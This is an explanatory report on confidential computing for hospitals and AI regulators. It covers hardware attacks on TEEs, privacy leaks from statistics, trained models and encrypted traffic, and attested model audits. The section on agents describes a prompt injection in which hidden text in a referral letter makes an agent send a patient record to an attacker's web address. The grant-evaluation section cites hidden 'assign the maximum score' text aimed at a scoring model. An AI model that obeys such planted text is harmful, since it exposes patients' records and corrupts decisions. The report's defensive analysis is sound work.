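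Firmware updates help because an AMD chip with old firmware can't sign attestation reports as an updated one. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest firmware values that include the fix for Fabricked: 29 for the EPYC 7003 series, 28 for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 for the 9005 series. A hospital can set these values as minimums in its attestation policy. AMD's advisory on Staleus gives no such values, although the fixes for both attacks came in the same platform releases on Zen 4 and Zen 5, so the hospital should ask its provider which release is installed.

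Updates offer much less protection against physical theft of a key. Chuang and colleagues stole a key from an Intel server that already met the latest requirements. New firmware could bring a new key, but an attacker who still had the server could steal that one the same way.

An allow-list of individual chips protects better against this threat. The provider registers the identity of every processor in its guarded data centres, and the hospital's software rejects all others, so a key taken from a server in someone's home is useless. The hospital has to trust whoever keeps the list, and an insider could still attack a registered machine.

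Requiring evidence from two chip makers, as Apple does for parts of its service in Google's data centres, also makes attacks harder. But the TEE.fail attack passed verification with a genuine Nvidia report borrowed from another computer. A second report helps only if something other than the first report shows that both chips are in the same server.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD say the interposer attacks fall outside their published threat models, though neither denies that the attacks work. Intel cites a 2021 paper, and AMD cites a table in its description of SEV-SNP. In its 2026 technical paper, Intel promises secrecy, integrity and replay protection against software attacks. It offers only partial secrecy against physical attackers, with no integrity protection in the default mode and no replay protection in any mode.

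Critics reply that customers buy confidential computing to protect data from whoever holds the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might get the brief access DDRop needs, including rogue technicians, anyone who tampers with a server during delivery, and authorities with legal power to demand access. Chuang and colleagues point to services that let anyone join with a home server that passes attestation. On those services, the most likely attacker is the operator, who has physical access to the server.

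The chip makers' documents stated that physical attacks were excluded, so customers who read them had fair warning. That exclusion was easier to accept when such attacks seemed to need a laboratory and $170,000 of equipment. An attack that needs only a $159 device and a few minutes of physical access is a realistic concern for any hospital that distrusts its provider. A hospital that trusts the provider and worries about remote intruders has less reason to change its plans.

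A flaw that is out of scope may still be fixed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access. AMD placed it outside the threat model but began releasing fixes in December 2025. The memory attacks are harder to fix because the weakness is in the chip's circuits.

Four kinds of defence are available or under discussion.

**Guarded data centres.** Intel advises customers to understand how well the platforms they rely on are physically protected. The DDRop and TEE.fail attacks require both control of the host's software and access to the hardware. A provider can make them harder by giving software control and hardware access to different people, and by never letting one person work on an open server alone. It also needs to check memory modules on delivery. None of these measures help when the aim is to check the data centre's owner, as in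 some governance uses.

Chuang and colleagues report that some services responded to TEE.fail by verifying that a server is in a known cloud data centre, and that several are adding lists of approved processors. These measures exclude machines in people's homes but don't stop a dishonest employee inside the data centre.

**Tamper detection.** Seals and switches can show that someone has opened a server, but the hospital depends on the provider to inspect them and report what it finds. Automatic checks are less reliable. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory down, which a provider might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. Intel's firmware checks for suspicious memory arrangements at start-up, but the Battering RAM device turns malicious only later, when someone flips a switch.

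**Better memory encryption.** A processor that encrypted every write differently and could recognise old data would remove the weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop. This is hard to do for a terabyte of memory without using too much space or time. Intel's cryptographic integrity mode is a partial step. Its check codes reveal altered data, but an old block's code is still valid if someone puts that block back in memory. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on stronger designs and expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. A hospital that rents a server today therefore has to assess the building's security and staff as well as the chip.

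## Controlling what leaves the environment

An approved program can run correctly in a TEE and still reveal secrets through its output. A table of results can reveal one patient's diagnosis, a model trained on patient records can repeat parts of them, and the size and timing of encrypted packets can show what a conversation is about. Each of these outputs needs its own controls, and so do AI agents that contact outside services while they work.

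### Two counts that reveal one patient

Suppose a research facility lets approved users ask for counts from a region's health records. A user asks how many patients at one clinic have HIV and gets 12. The user then asks the same question but leaves out women born on 3 May 1961, and gets 11. A user who knows that a neighbour is the only woman at the clinic with that birthday can learn that she has HIV by comparing the two counts, which output checkers call differencing.

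Many facilities set a minimum group size, such as 10 people, and refuse to release any smaller count. This rule blocks a direct query about the neighbour, which would return a count of 1, but it allows the counts of 12 and 11, even though they differ by only 1. It also fails when everyone in a group has the same result. If all 40 patients on a ward tested positive, releasing that count reveals each patient's result. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, call this class disclosure.

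Query limits are a second defence. The facility can cap the number of questions per user and refuse a question about almost the same group as an earlier one. But two users can ask one question each and compare answers, so the facility has to check each request against everything it has released to anyone. This is harder when a chatbot answers questions about the records, because users can describe the same group in many ways.

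Checkers save time by sorting outputs by risk. Ritchie and colleagues describe a convention under which frequency tables and percentiles need checking every time, while the coefficients of an ordinary regression need only a brief look. Adding one person to a regression changes every coefficient, so someone comparing the results with and without that person cannot simply subtract one from the other to find that person's data.

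### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy deals with differencing by adding random noise to each answer. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon (ε). Take two versions of a database, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's record. A noisy calculation M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S

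where e is about 2.718. When epsilon is small, any result is almost equally likely with either version of the record, so the result reveals little about that patient.

The usual method for counts draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. One patient can change a count by at most 1, so the method sets the distribution's scale to 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the noise moves each answer by 2 on average. The user might get 14 and 10 instead of 12 and 11, and can no longer tell whether the neighbour accounts for the difference.

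The definition also limits how much anyone can learn. Suppose the user initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the neighbour has HIV, or odds of 1 to 1. An answer with ε = 0.5 can multiply those odds by at most e^0.5, or 1.65, which raises the chance to at most 62 percent. The epsilons of successive answers add up. Two such answers have a total ε of 1, which can raise the chance to 73 percent, and ten have a total of 5, which can raise it to more than 99 percent.

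A user could ask the same question a hundred times and average out the noise, so the facility needs a privacy budget, a total epsilon after which it stops answering. *From Static Records to Virtual Digital Patients*, a proposal for governing medical data, calls for a defined noise mechanism, a budget and a running record of how much of the budget each query has used.

The noise hardly matters in a count of 40,000 but can badly distort a count of 12, so the method works better for statistics on large groups than on rare diseases. It does not work for the hospital's discharge letters, because each letter has to depend on one patient's record. The hospital can only control who receives them.

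### What a trained model remembers

A model memorises a passage when training makes that exact passage a very likely output, and someone may then be able to extract it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a researcher gives the model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether its output matches the next 50 exactly.

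A match does not prove memorisation, since a capable model can also guess a stock phrase or copy text from its prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on similar text that was not in the training data. Earlier estimates of the memorised share of training sequences range from 0.1 to 10 percent, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), but they depend heavily on the model, the data and the test.

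In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to suggest diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale New Haven Health. To measure memorization, they gave the model part of each record and looked for runs of 30 tokens in its output that matched the original.

| Length of prompt | Matches before training on the records | Matches after |
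|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0% | 2.3% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The "before" column roughly measures how predictable hospital prose is, so most of the matches after training come from memorisation. In 10,000 outputs, the trained model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

The experiment was a harsh test because the researchers deliberately left in identifying details that a facility would normally remove, and used prompts of 500 tokens from a patient's file, which an outsider would rarely have. But removing names would not have solved the problem. When the researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped with the source records, they found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive items, such as family relationships and histories of substance use.

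Stopping training early does not reliably prevent memorisation either. In a related model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

### Finding out who was in the training data

A model can reveal private information about a patient without reproducing any of the patient's record. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. If the developer used only cancer patients' records, learning that the person's record was among them reveals that the person has cancer.

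The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on. The attacker submits a record and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models trained on other data. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, applied this method to diagnostic models for seven medical data sets, including X-rays, heart traces and emergency records. They trained 200 models per data set, each on about half of the patients, chosen at random, to measure the risk to each person separately.

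The researchers scored each patient's risk from 0.5, where the attacker can only guess, to 1, where the attacker is always right. The overall scores were close to 0.5, yet every data set included a few patients whom the attack identified almost perfectly. Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin photographs, no patient scored 0.95 or higher with the smallest model, but about 1 in 10 did with a much larger one. (That data set does not identify patients, so the researchers treated each photograph as a separate person.) Unusual patients were most at risk. In a breast-screening data set, images with suspicious findings were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole set.

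These were image and record classifiers. For language models, an attack's success can vary widely with the data. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), one standard attack on a 3-billion-weight Llama model identified 29 percent of the training examples from one medical data set and 5 percent from another, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

Letting users query a model without giving them its weights protects the data only partially, because Knolle and colleagues' attack needs only one query about the target record. Federated learning doesn't help against this attack, because it targets the finished model.

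Training with differential privacy helps by limiting how much each record can change the weights and adding noise to every update. Knolle and colleagues found that smaller values of epsilon reduced the risk for all patients. But developers must decide whether epsilon applies to each record or each person. The breast-screening set has 360,159 images of 19,429 women, about 18 each. If ε = 1 applies to each image, the simple worst-case guarantee for a woman with 18 images is ε = 18, which is practically no guarantee. The measured risk was much lower, but at ε = 1 some patients' risk still exceeded the limit implied by the per-record guarantee. Knolle and colleagues therefore recommend setting epsilon per patient.

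Another approach is to share a "student" model trained to imitate the original on less sensitive text. *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* reports that an attack scored 0.71 against a deliberately overtrained original and 0.55 against its student. This is weak evidence for the method, because that student had failed to learn and gave nearly the same output every time.

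### How research facilities decide whether a model may leave

Trusted research environments check every result before release, but their checks were designed for tables and graphs. A trained model may be a file of millions of numbers that nobody can read. Some models, such as support vector machines, store training records in that file. Ritchie and colleagues warn that researchers may not know this and that checkers can't always tell records from ordinary parameters.

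In 2022, a UK project called GRAIMATTER worked on controlling what trained models disclose. It covered software for measuring the risk, legal controls, and training for staff and researchers. Its recommendations, published by Jefferson, Liley and colleagues in *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*, include having a machine learning expert double-check models, because even careful researchers can overlook a risk.

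The follow-up project SACRO worked on turning the advice into practical tools and guidance. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes its software, SACRO-ML. Before training, the software checks for choices likely to make a model unsafe, such as allowing a decision tree to have branches that contain only one patient. This helps researchers avoid spending weeks on a model that the facility will refuse to release. After training, it runs simulated attacks on the finished model, including membership inference, and reports how well they worked.

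The newest guidance is RELEASE-AI, from Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*. It divides a project into six phases, from design to release, and assigns each of its 28 recommendations to a role, such as the researcher or the output checker. It also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. Instead of releasing a high-risk model, a facility can let people query it through a controlled service.

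These tests have several gaps:

- **Averages.** A tool that reports one score for the whole data set can pass a model that exposes a few patients almost completely, as Knolle and colleagues showed.
- **Unknown attacks.** A simulated attack shows only that this method failed. Someone may find a better one after the weights are public, and the facility can't recall them.
- **Hidden data.** A dishonest researcher could conceal records among the weights. Ritchie and colleagues found no clear method for detecting this.
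- **Near copies.** An attacker may reconstruct a scan that is blurred but recognisable to someone who treated the patient. Facilities have no agreed rule for how close is too close.
- **Language models.** Ritchie and colleagues concentrated on structured data, such as tables of medical records, and considered large language models less suitable for development in these facilities. A model trained on clinical notes therefore needs an extraction test like Li and colleagues' as well.

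A statistician may request dozens of tables, but a machine-learning project usually releases only one final model, so facilities can spend several days reviewing it.

### What encrypted answers reveal

Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the text but not its length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of the word "severability". DeepSeek's model splits it into "sever" and "ability", so an eavesdropper who subtracts the constant sees lengths of 5 and 7. OpenAI's GPT splits it into three pieces, with lengths of 2, 3 and 7. A long reply reveals hundreds of these lengths, along with the time between packets. A TEE does not hide this information, even from the provider.

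McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested how well an eavesdropper could recognise one topic. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with about 11,700 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing alone. They project that, with one such conversation for every 10,000 others, an observer could find a fifth of the conversations on the topic without a false alarm for 17 of the models. The projection goes well beyond the traffic they collected, so the real error rate could be higher. But an observer with more data could do better, since accuracy on one model kept improving as they added examples.

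Three defences were compared using a version of GPT-4o mini on which they worked unusually poorly. A perfect attack scores 100 percent.

| Defence | How it works | Attack score without it | Attack score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Sends fake packets among the real ones | 98.1% | 93.3% |

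Batching worked much better on most of the other models tested. Packet injection doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral chose random padding. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) states that its padding weakens the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, agree for current methods but warn that better attacks could change this.

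One reason for more caution is that Zhang and colleagues recovered about 70 percent of the content of medical and legal conversations, including the users' prompts, from services with various partial defences. Their attacker could use the same application to collect examples, and the fixed format of the medical prompts made guessing easier. The hospital's letters also follow a format, and a curious colleague could collect examples in the same way.

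They also found that an application can undo its model supplier's protection against eavesdropping. Many companies build a chat page on another company's model. The supplier may pad or batch its packets, but the chat page unpacks the text and streams it to the user one token at a time. In a test with ten medical topics, an eavesdropper identified the topic correctly 73 percent of the time from a direct connection to GPT-4o and 92 percent of the time from a chat page built on it. A private inference service should therefore add its padding inside the TEE, in the program that encrypts the reply for the hospital.

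Newer results suggest that hiding packet sizes alone is not enough. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used only the encrypted replies of ten small open models to sort prompts into six categories, such as code and summaries, with 67 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for guessing. When each group of features was used alone, timing was the most informative.

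The hospital can avoid most of this by not streaming. A discharge letter doesn't need to appear word by word, so the service can finish the letter, pad it to a fixed size and send it all at once. The time taken still hints at the letter's length, so the service could also hold every letter until a fixed time after the request. Prompts leak their length too. *OTRO* (2026), a design for hiding how a confidential service processes prompts, rounds request lengths up to a few standard sizes.

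Billing records that show token counts for each request can leak information despite these controls. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier research showing that the number of tokens in a reply can reveal a translation's language or the category a classifier chose. The provider should therefore bill by monthly totals rather than by request.

### Agents that call outside tools

An AI agent can search the web, query databases or send messages on its own initiative, and each of these actions sends data out of the TEE. If the hospital's agent checks a patient's medicines by searching a public website for "warfarin interaction HIV drugs 64-year-old Oakham", it discloses the patient's age, town and medicines to that website. The isolation still holds and every attestation report remains valid, because the approved program is doing what its developers built it to do.

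An attacker can also cause such a leak. A referral letter might contain hidden text that tells the agent to add the patient's record to the end of a certain web address and open it. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models can't reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading. The request carries the record out of the TEE to the attacker over an encrypted connection that the provider can't read.

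The most useful defence is a short list of permitted destinations, with everything else blocked. Ordinary code in the measured software has to enforce the list, since a manipulated model could ignore a rule in its instructions. The list should also cover name lookups. Before a computer connects to a website, it requests the site's address from a name server, and an attacker who runs that server can read anything the agent has put in the name.

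The agent can still leak data through a permitted destination, such as a search engine or a site where anyone can post. The hospital can limit this by restricting what each tool accepts. A medicines tool, for example, could accept only codes from a fixed list of 2,048 drugs instead of free text. Each call could then carry at most 11 bits of information in its code, and the software should cap the number of calls. Keeping a copy of the drug database inside the TEE would be better still, because the agent could look up drugs without contacting an outside service.

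When a task requires the open web, the developer can split it between two agents. One reads the records without network access, and the other browses the web without seeing any records. Only questions in a fixed format pass between them, except for free text that a staff member has approved.

Encryption doesn't fully hide what agents are doing. Pouryousef and colleagues ran teams of agents on ten kinds of task and watched the encrypted traffic between one agent and its model. From that traffic alone, they identified the team's task 67 to 78 percent of the time, depending on how the team was organised. All the agents used the same small model in a laboratory, so accuracy may differ on a busy commercial network.

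### A release procedure

A facility or hospital can combine these controls in one procedure. The person who wants an output released should never be the only one who checks it.

| Output | Who checks | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Table or count | Software first, then a trained output checker | Every group meets the minimum size; no earlier release differs from this one by only a few people; the query fits the privacy budget |
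| Trained model | An output checker and a machine-learning expert from outside the project | The file contains no training records; attacks do little better than guessing for every patient, not just on average; extraction is no higher than on similar text the model never saw |
| Live service or agent | A security engineer who did not build it | Captured packets have the agreed sizes and timing; a test agent cannot reach a forbidden address |

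No accepted standard defines "little better than guessing", so the facility has to set a figure before it sees the results. For membership inference, one reasonable measure is the share of true members an attack finds at a fixed false alarm rate. An attack that finds about 1 percent of members at a 1 percent false alarm rate is no better than chance. Scoring every patient requires training many copies of the model, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. For a large language model, the facility can test a sample that includes the most unusual patients and require training with patient-level differential privacy.

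The log should record who asked for the release and why, a hash of the exact file, the version of each test, the scores, the decision and the reasons for it. *From Static Records to Virtual Digital Patients* recommends audit identifiers that link each query to its approval or refusal and to any later release. The log should include refusals because a series of refused narrow queries may show that someone is trying to single out a patient. The log contains sensitive details, so it needs the same protection as the results.

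A researcher whose output is refused should be able to appeal to a panel that took no part in the first decision. Some data repositories already have disclosure review boards, separate from the committees that grant access, which could hear these appeals. The panel can offer a safer version, such as wider age bands in a table or query access to a model instead of its weights. The organisation responsible for the data should have an equal right to challenge an approval, and the file should stay in the environment until the deadline for a challenge has passed. Patients will rarely hear about a particular release, so the panel should include someone who represents them.

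If the facility doubts that a model is safe to release, it should not approve the release just because someone has signed a promise not to attack the model. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* notes that repositories often lack the staff and legal powers to enforce such agreements, and that suspending a user's access is unlikely to be much of a deterrent.

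## Using an environment to show that rules were followed

A regulator can use a TEE to check a company whose secrets it is not allowed to see. The company runs an agreed test inside the TEE, and the TEE signs the result. The regulator learns the result, for example that a model correctly answered 96 percent of a set of questions about drug doses, but never receives the model's weights, the training data or the company's code.

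Without such a method, regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and places extra duties on the model's developer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures for computing power and had no independent technical way to check them.

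### From cloud records to signed results

The idea grew out of compute governance, which regulates AI through the chips and data centres it needs. As Ansari recounts, two groups of researchers developed much of it in 2024. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued that computing power is easier to detect, restrict and measure than data or algorithms. Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries by keeping records on large customers, checking their claims and cutting off those that break the rules.

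A cloud company already records how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because it needs the figures for billing. Those records can suggest that a customer is training a large model, but they can't show which data the customer used or whether a safety test took place. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could not yet verify such details without looking at the customer's code or data, but noted that confidential computing was getting close to making this possible.

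Ansari lists three facts that a developer might prove with a TEE: that a safety test gave a particular result, that a prohibited data set was not used in training, and that training stayed below a limit on computing power. The pilots so far have dealt with the first.

### An audit in five steps

An auditor who tests a model through the developer's ordinary service has to send it the test questions. The developer might then train the next model on them, perhaps by accident, and that model's score would not mean much. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. The auditor could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers of the most advanced models rarely hand over the weights.

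Suppose a health regulator requires any model that drafts discharge letters to answer at least 95 percent of dosage questions correctly. An auditor has written 2,000 questions and keeps them secret. The audit could follow the protocol described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), with the added condition that the developer also approves the evaluation code.

1. The auditor and the developer read the evaluation code, approve it and work out its measurement. The code may output only one number, the score.
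2. One of them starts a TEE with this code. The TEE creates a key pair and produces an attestation report that contains the public key. Both sides check the report.
3. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the questions, each in a way that only this TEE can undo.
4. The TEE decrypts and hashes both. It then puts the questions to the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither side's files can interfere with the hashing or signing.
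5. The TEE signs a record of the result, publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.

The signed record might look like this, with shortened hashes:

| Field | Value | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 5d70 | The software that ran the audit, including the evaluation code |
| Model hash | 7c1e | The exact weights |
| Test hash | 40ab | The exact set of questions |
| Score | 96.2% | The result |

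If the TEE is sound, the record shows that the developer can't have copied the questions and the auditor can't have copied the weights, because neither ever had the other's material in readable form. Nobody can have improved the score afterwards, since a changed record would no longer match its signature. If a competitor complains that it faced a harder test, the regulator can compare the test hashes in the two records.

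If the output weren't limited to one number, the auditor could hide code that smuggles out the weights. A score from 0.0 to 100.0 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits of information. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, contains 32 billion bits.

The regulator also needs to know that patients' letters come from model 7c1e and not from a cheaper one that the developer never submitted. Schnabl and colleagues add a protocol to check this. When the public service starts, its TEE hashes the weights and stops if the hash doesn't match that of the audited model. It can then sign each reply together with the prompt, the model hash and the audit score. The same method could help the operator of a self-driving car prove in court that the car was running an audited model at the time of an accident.

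### When each side's code is secret too

The first step works only if both sides can read all the code. But the developer's inference code and the auditor's scoring method may both contain trade secrets, and neither side wants to approve a program it can't read.

Trask and colleagues solve this with redaction and a list of permitted functions. A model's inference code consists largely of calls to public libraries, such as "multiply these two matrices", but the order in which the developer combines them may be secret. The developer shows the auditor most of the code and blacks out the sensitive parts. Software in the TEE checks that the hidden parts call only functions on the list, none of which can open a network connection or write data where it could leak. The auditor can hide parts of the scoring code in the same way.

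Each side can also upload a mock version of its asset, such as a toy model or made-up questions, so the other side can write and test code against it. Whoever starts the TEE gains only the power to switch it off.

### What a prototype without a GPU cost

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. For comparison, they ran the compressed model outside the TEE and an uncompressed one on a GPU.

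| | In the TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's summary gives a cost of 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor. The audit inside the TEE cost about 48 times as much. At these speeds, a test of a million tokens would take more than six days in the TEE and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

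The TEE slowed the processor by only 10 percent, although it needed a larger and more expensive machine. Most of the gap comes from the missing GPU, so it is a poor guide to the overhead of an audit on a current confidential GPU.

The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the compressed model as a valid approximation, but in their own test it scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge, partly because of the compression. The statement proves where the compressed model came from but not that the two models behave alike. A regulator should therefore require an audit of the version that people will use.

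Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several chip makers, so that each reader of the result can choose which maker to trust. This makes it harder to fake a score, but it also puts the weights and questions at greater risk, because an attacker needs to break only one TEE to read them.

The cost of such audits could fall on developers instead of regulators, who often have small budgets.

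### From five rows of public data to a commercial model

The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software that lets organisations approve and run code on each other's data without seeing it. In 2024 OpenMined tested an audit of this kind with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology data set in place of the institute's secret tests. The evaluation ran on an H100 GPU and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

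The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on the computation and approving it. They found the security details hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

That pilot did not protect anything secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the pilot as mainly useful for showing which security features were still missing.

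Tests with real secrets followed in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had opened a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to two outside evaluators in this way. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which try to elicit content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

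The pilot is the best evidence so far that two organisations will trust a TEE with assets they care about. It was still a modest test, because Flash Lite is a lightweight model from 2025 and the machine type that Trask and colleagues name has a single H100. They say the slowdown is below 5 percent, but that figure comes from a 2023 article about the H100, not from the pilot.

Google's role also weakens the guarantee to the evaluators, because in this pilot it owned both the model and the data centre. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider and a chip maker would have to collude to break the protection. But the memory attacks published since 2025 work without the chip maker's help and require only access to the server and control of its software. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts, but an evaluator that seriously distrusted a developer should ask for a server in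 a building the developer doesn't own.

Similar projects are under way elsewhere. MLCommons has tested encrypted medical imaging models in Google's cloud TEEs. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft, and plans to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

### A signed record for each grant application

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a record for every decision that a model helps to make, whereas an audit produces one record per model. In the paper's setting, a public agency uses a language model to score research proposals before a human panel decides. The agency keeps the scoring rules secret because applicants could otherwise tailor their proposals to the model instead of focusing on the science. But a rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used a different model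 or gave it only part of the proposal.

Before the competition, the agency publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt in a transparency log. When a proposal arrives, software hashes the original file and removes hidden content, such as "assign the maximum score" written in white text on a white page. It notes the deletion and hashes the cleaned text. The TEE then scores that text and signs a bundle containing both hashes, the measurement of the model and rules, the time and the full evaluation.

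If the applicant appeals, an independent auditor can check that the first hash matches the submitted file and that the measurement matches the published one. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the auditor should also repeat it and check that the result matches the second hash. Otherwise the agency could remove a strong paragraph along with the hidden text without being detected.

Bicakci notes that the bundle proves the declared model applied the declared rules to this text, but not that the rules were fair or the score deserved. He recommends that someone other than the agency keep the list of approved hashes. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements, so the resources needed to produce thousands of bundles are unknown.

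### Keeping weights from state attackers

Some safety rules concern a model's weights, because none of the developer's controls apply to a stolen copy of a dangerous model. The 2024 RAND study on securing weights, led by Sella Nevo, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. A developer at level 4 should be able to stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, chiefly state intelligence services. A developer at level 5 should be able to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable of these organisations.

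Both levels in effect require the key management service to run inside the TEE, because a state might recruit or blackmail one of the developer's administrators. If the key never leaves the TEE and no administrator can change the rules for its use, a compromised administrator has nothing useful to steal.

Current server TEEs can't provide level 5 by themselves, because an intelligence service could plausibly carry out a physical attack such as DDRop. Guards, background checks and tamper-resistant hardware have to provide the remaining protection.

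Developers broadly accept the need for secure environments. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that OpenAI has called for trusted computing on AI chips and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. They also see a benefit for governance, because competitors may be more willing to match a developer's security promise if the developer can back it up with attestation.

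Their agenda ranks confidential computing as the field's fourth most important priority, behind a national deterrence strategy, information sharing and permission systems for AI agents. A tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranks eighth.

Confidential computing does not appear in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a score that weighs importance against the effort required and the work already under way. The effort is considerable because developers have to manage keys at scale and investigate incidents without looking inside the TEE, and chip makers have no common attestation format. Existing work by cloud companies and AI developers also lowers the score, so the omission doesn't mean that confidential computing is a poor investment.

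The rankings are the opinions of a small group of experts. Fourteen people took part in the scoring workshop, and seven others judged how hard each item would be. Several of the researchers work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security assessments to AI developers and helped design the study. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

### How ready the methods are

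Ansari has rated 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and, in *Beyond Training* (2026), another 20 that apply when a model is in use. Both sets use a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table lists the ratings most relevant to proving compliance.

| Method | Taxonomy | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the data centre | Hardware, April 2026 | Currently deployable |
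| A TEE proves facts about a workload | Hardware | Requires research and development |
| A developer proves how it trained a model, using saved snapshots that inspectors can replay | Hardware | Requires research and development |
| The chip counts its own operations | Hardware | Requires research and development |
| Several governments must sign before a training run can start | Hardware | Speculative |
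| The developer reports its own test results | Inference, September 2026 | Currently deployable |
| A TEE proves which model is answering | Inference | Near-term |
| A TEE or similar method signs test results | Inference | Requires research and development |
| Each reply carries a certificate of its origin | Inference | Requires research and development |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments. For the inference taxonomy, a second person independently rated seven of the 20 methods and agreed on five. The ratings also depend on who the method has to stop. Ansari considered none of the 20 inference methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

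The inference taxonomy's rating for signed test results, "requires research and development", already looks too cautious. It means roughly five to ten years, but Schnabl and colleagues had a working prototype in 2025, and Google DeepMind's pilot took place three months after Ansari collected the documentation behind the ratings. Nobody sells such audits as a routine service yet, though for a model that fits on one server, the remaining work is mainly engineering and agreement between the parties.

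The hardware rating depends partly on an outdated claim. Ansari, citing an earlier paper, writes that confidential GPUs do not yet support workloads that use several GPUs at once, and Schnabl and colleagues made a similar claim in 2025. Asad and Grunseid have since run and trained models on eight B200s in confidential mode. Such a server can hold a model with a trillion weights, so an auditor could test many large models in a TEE today.

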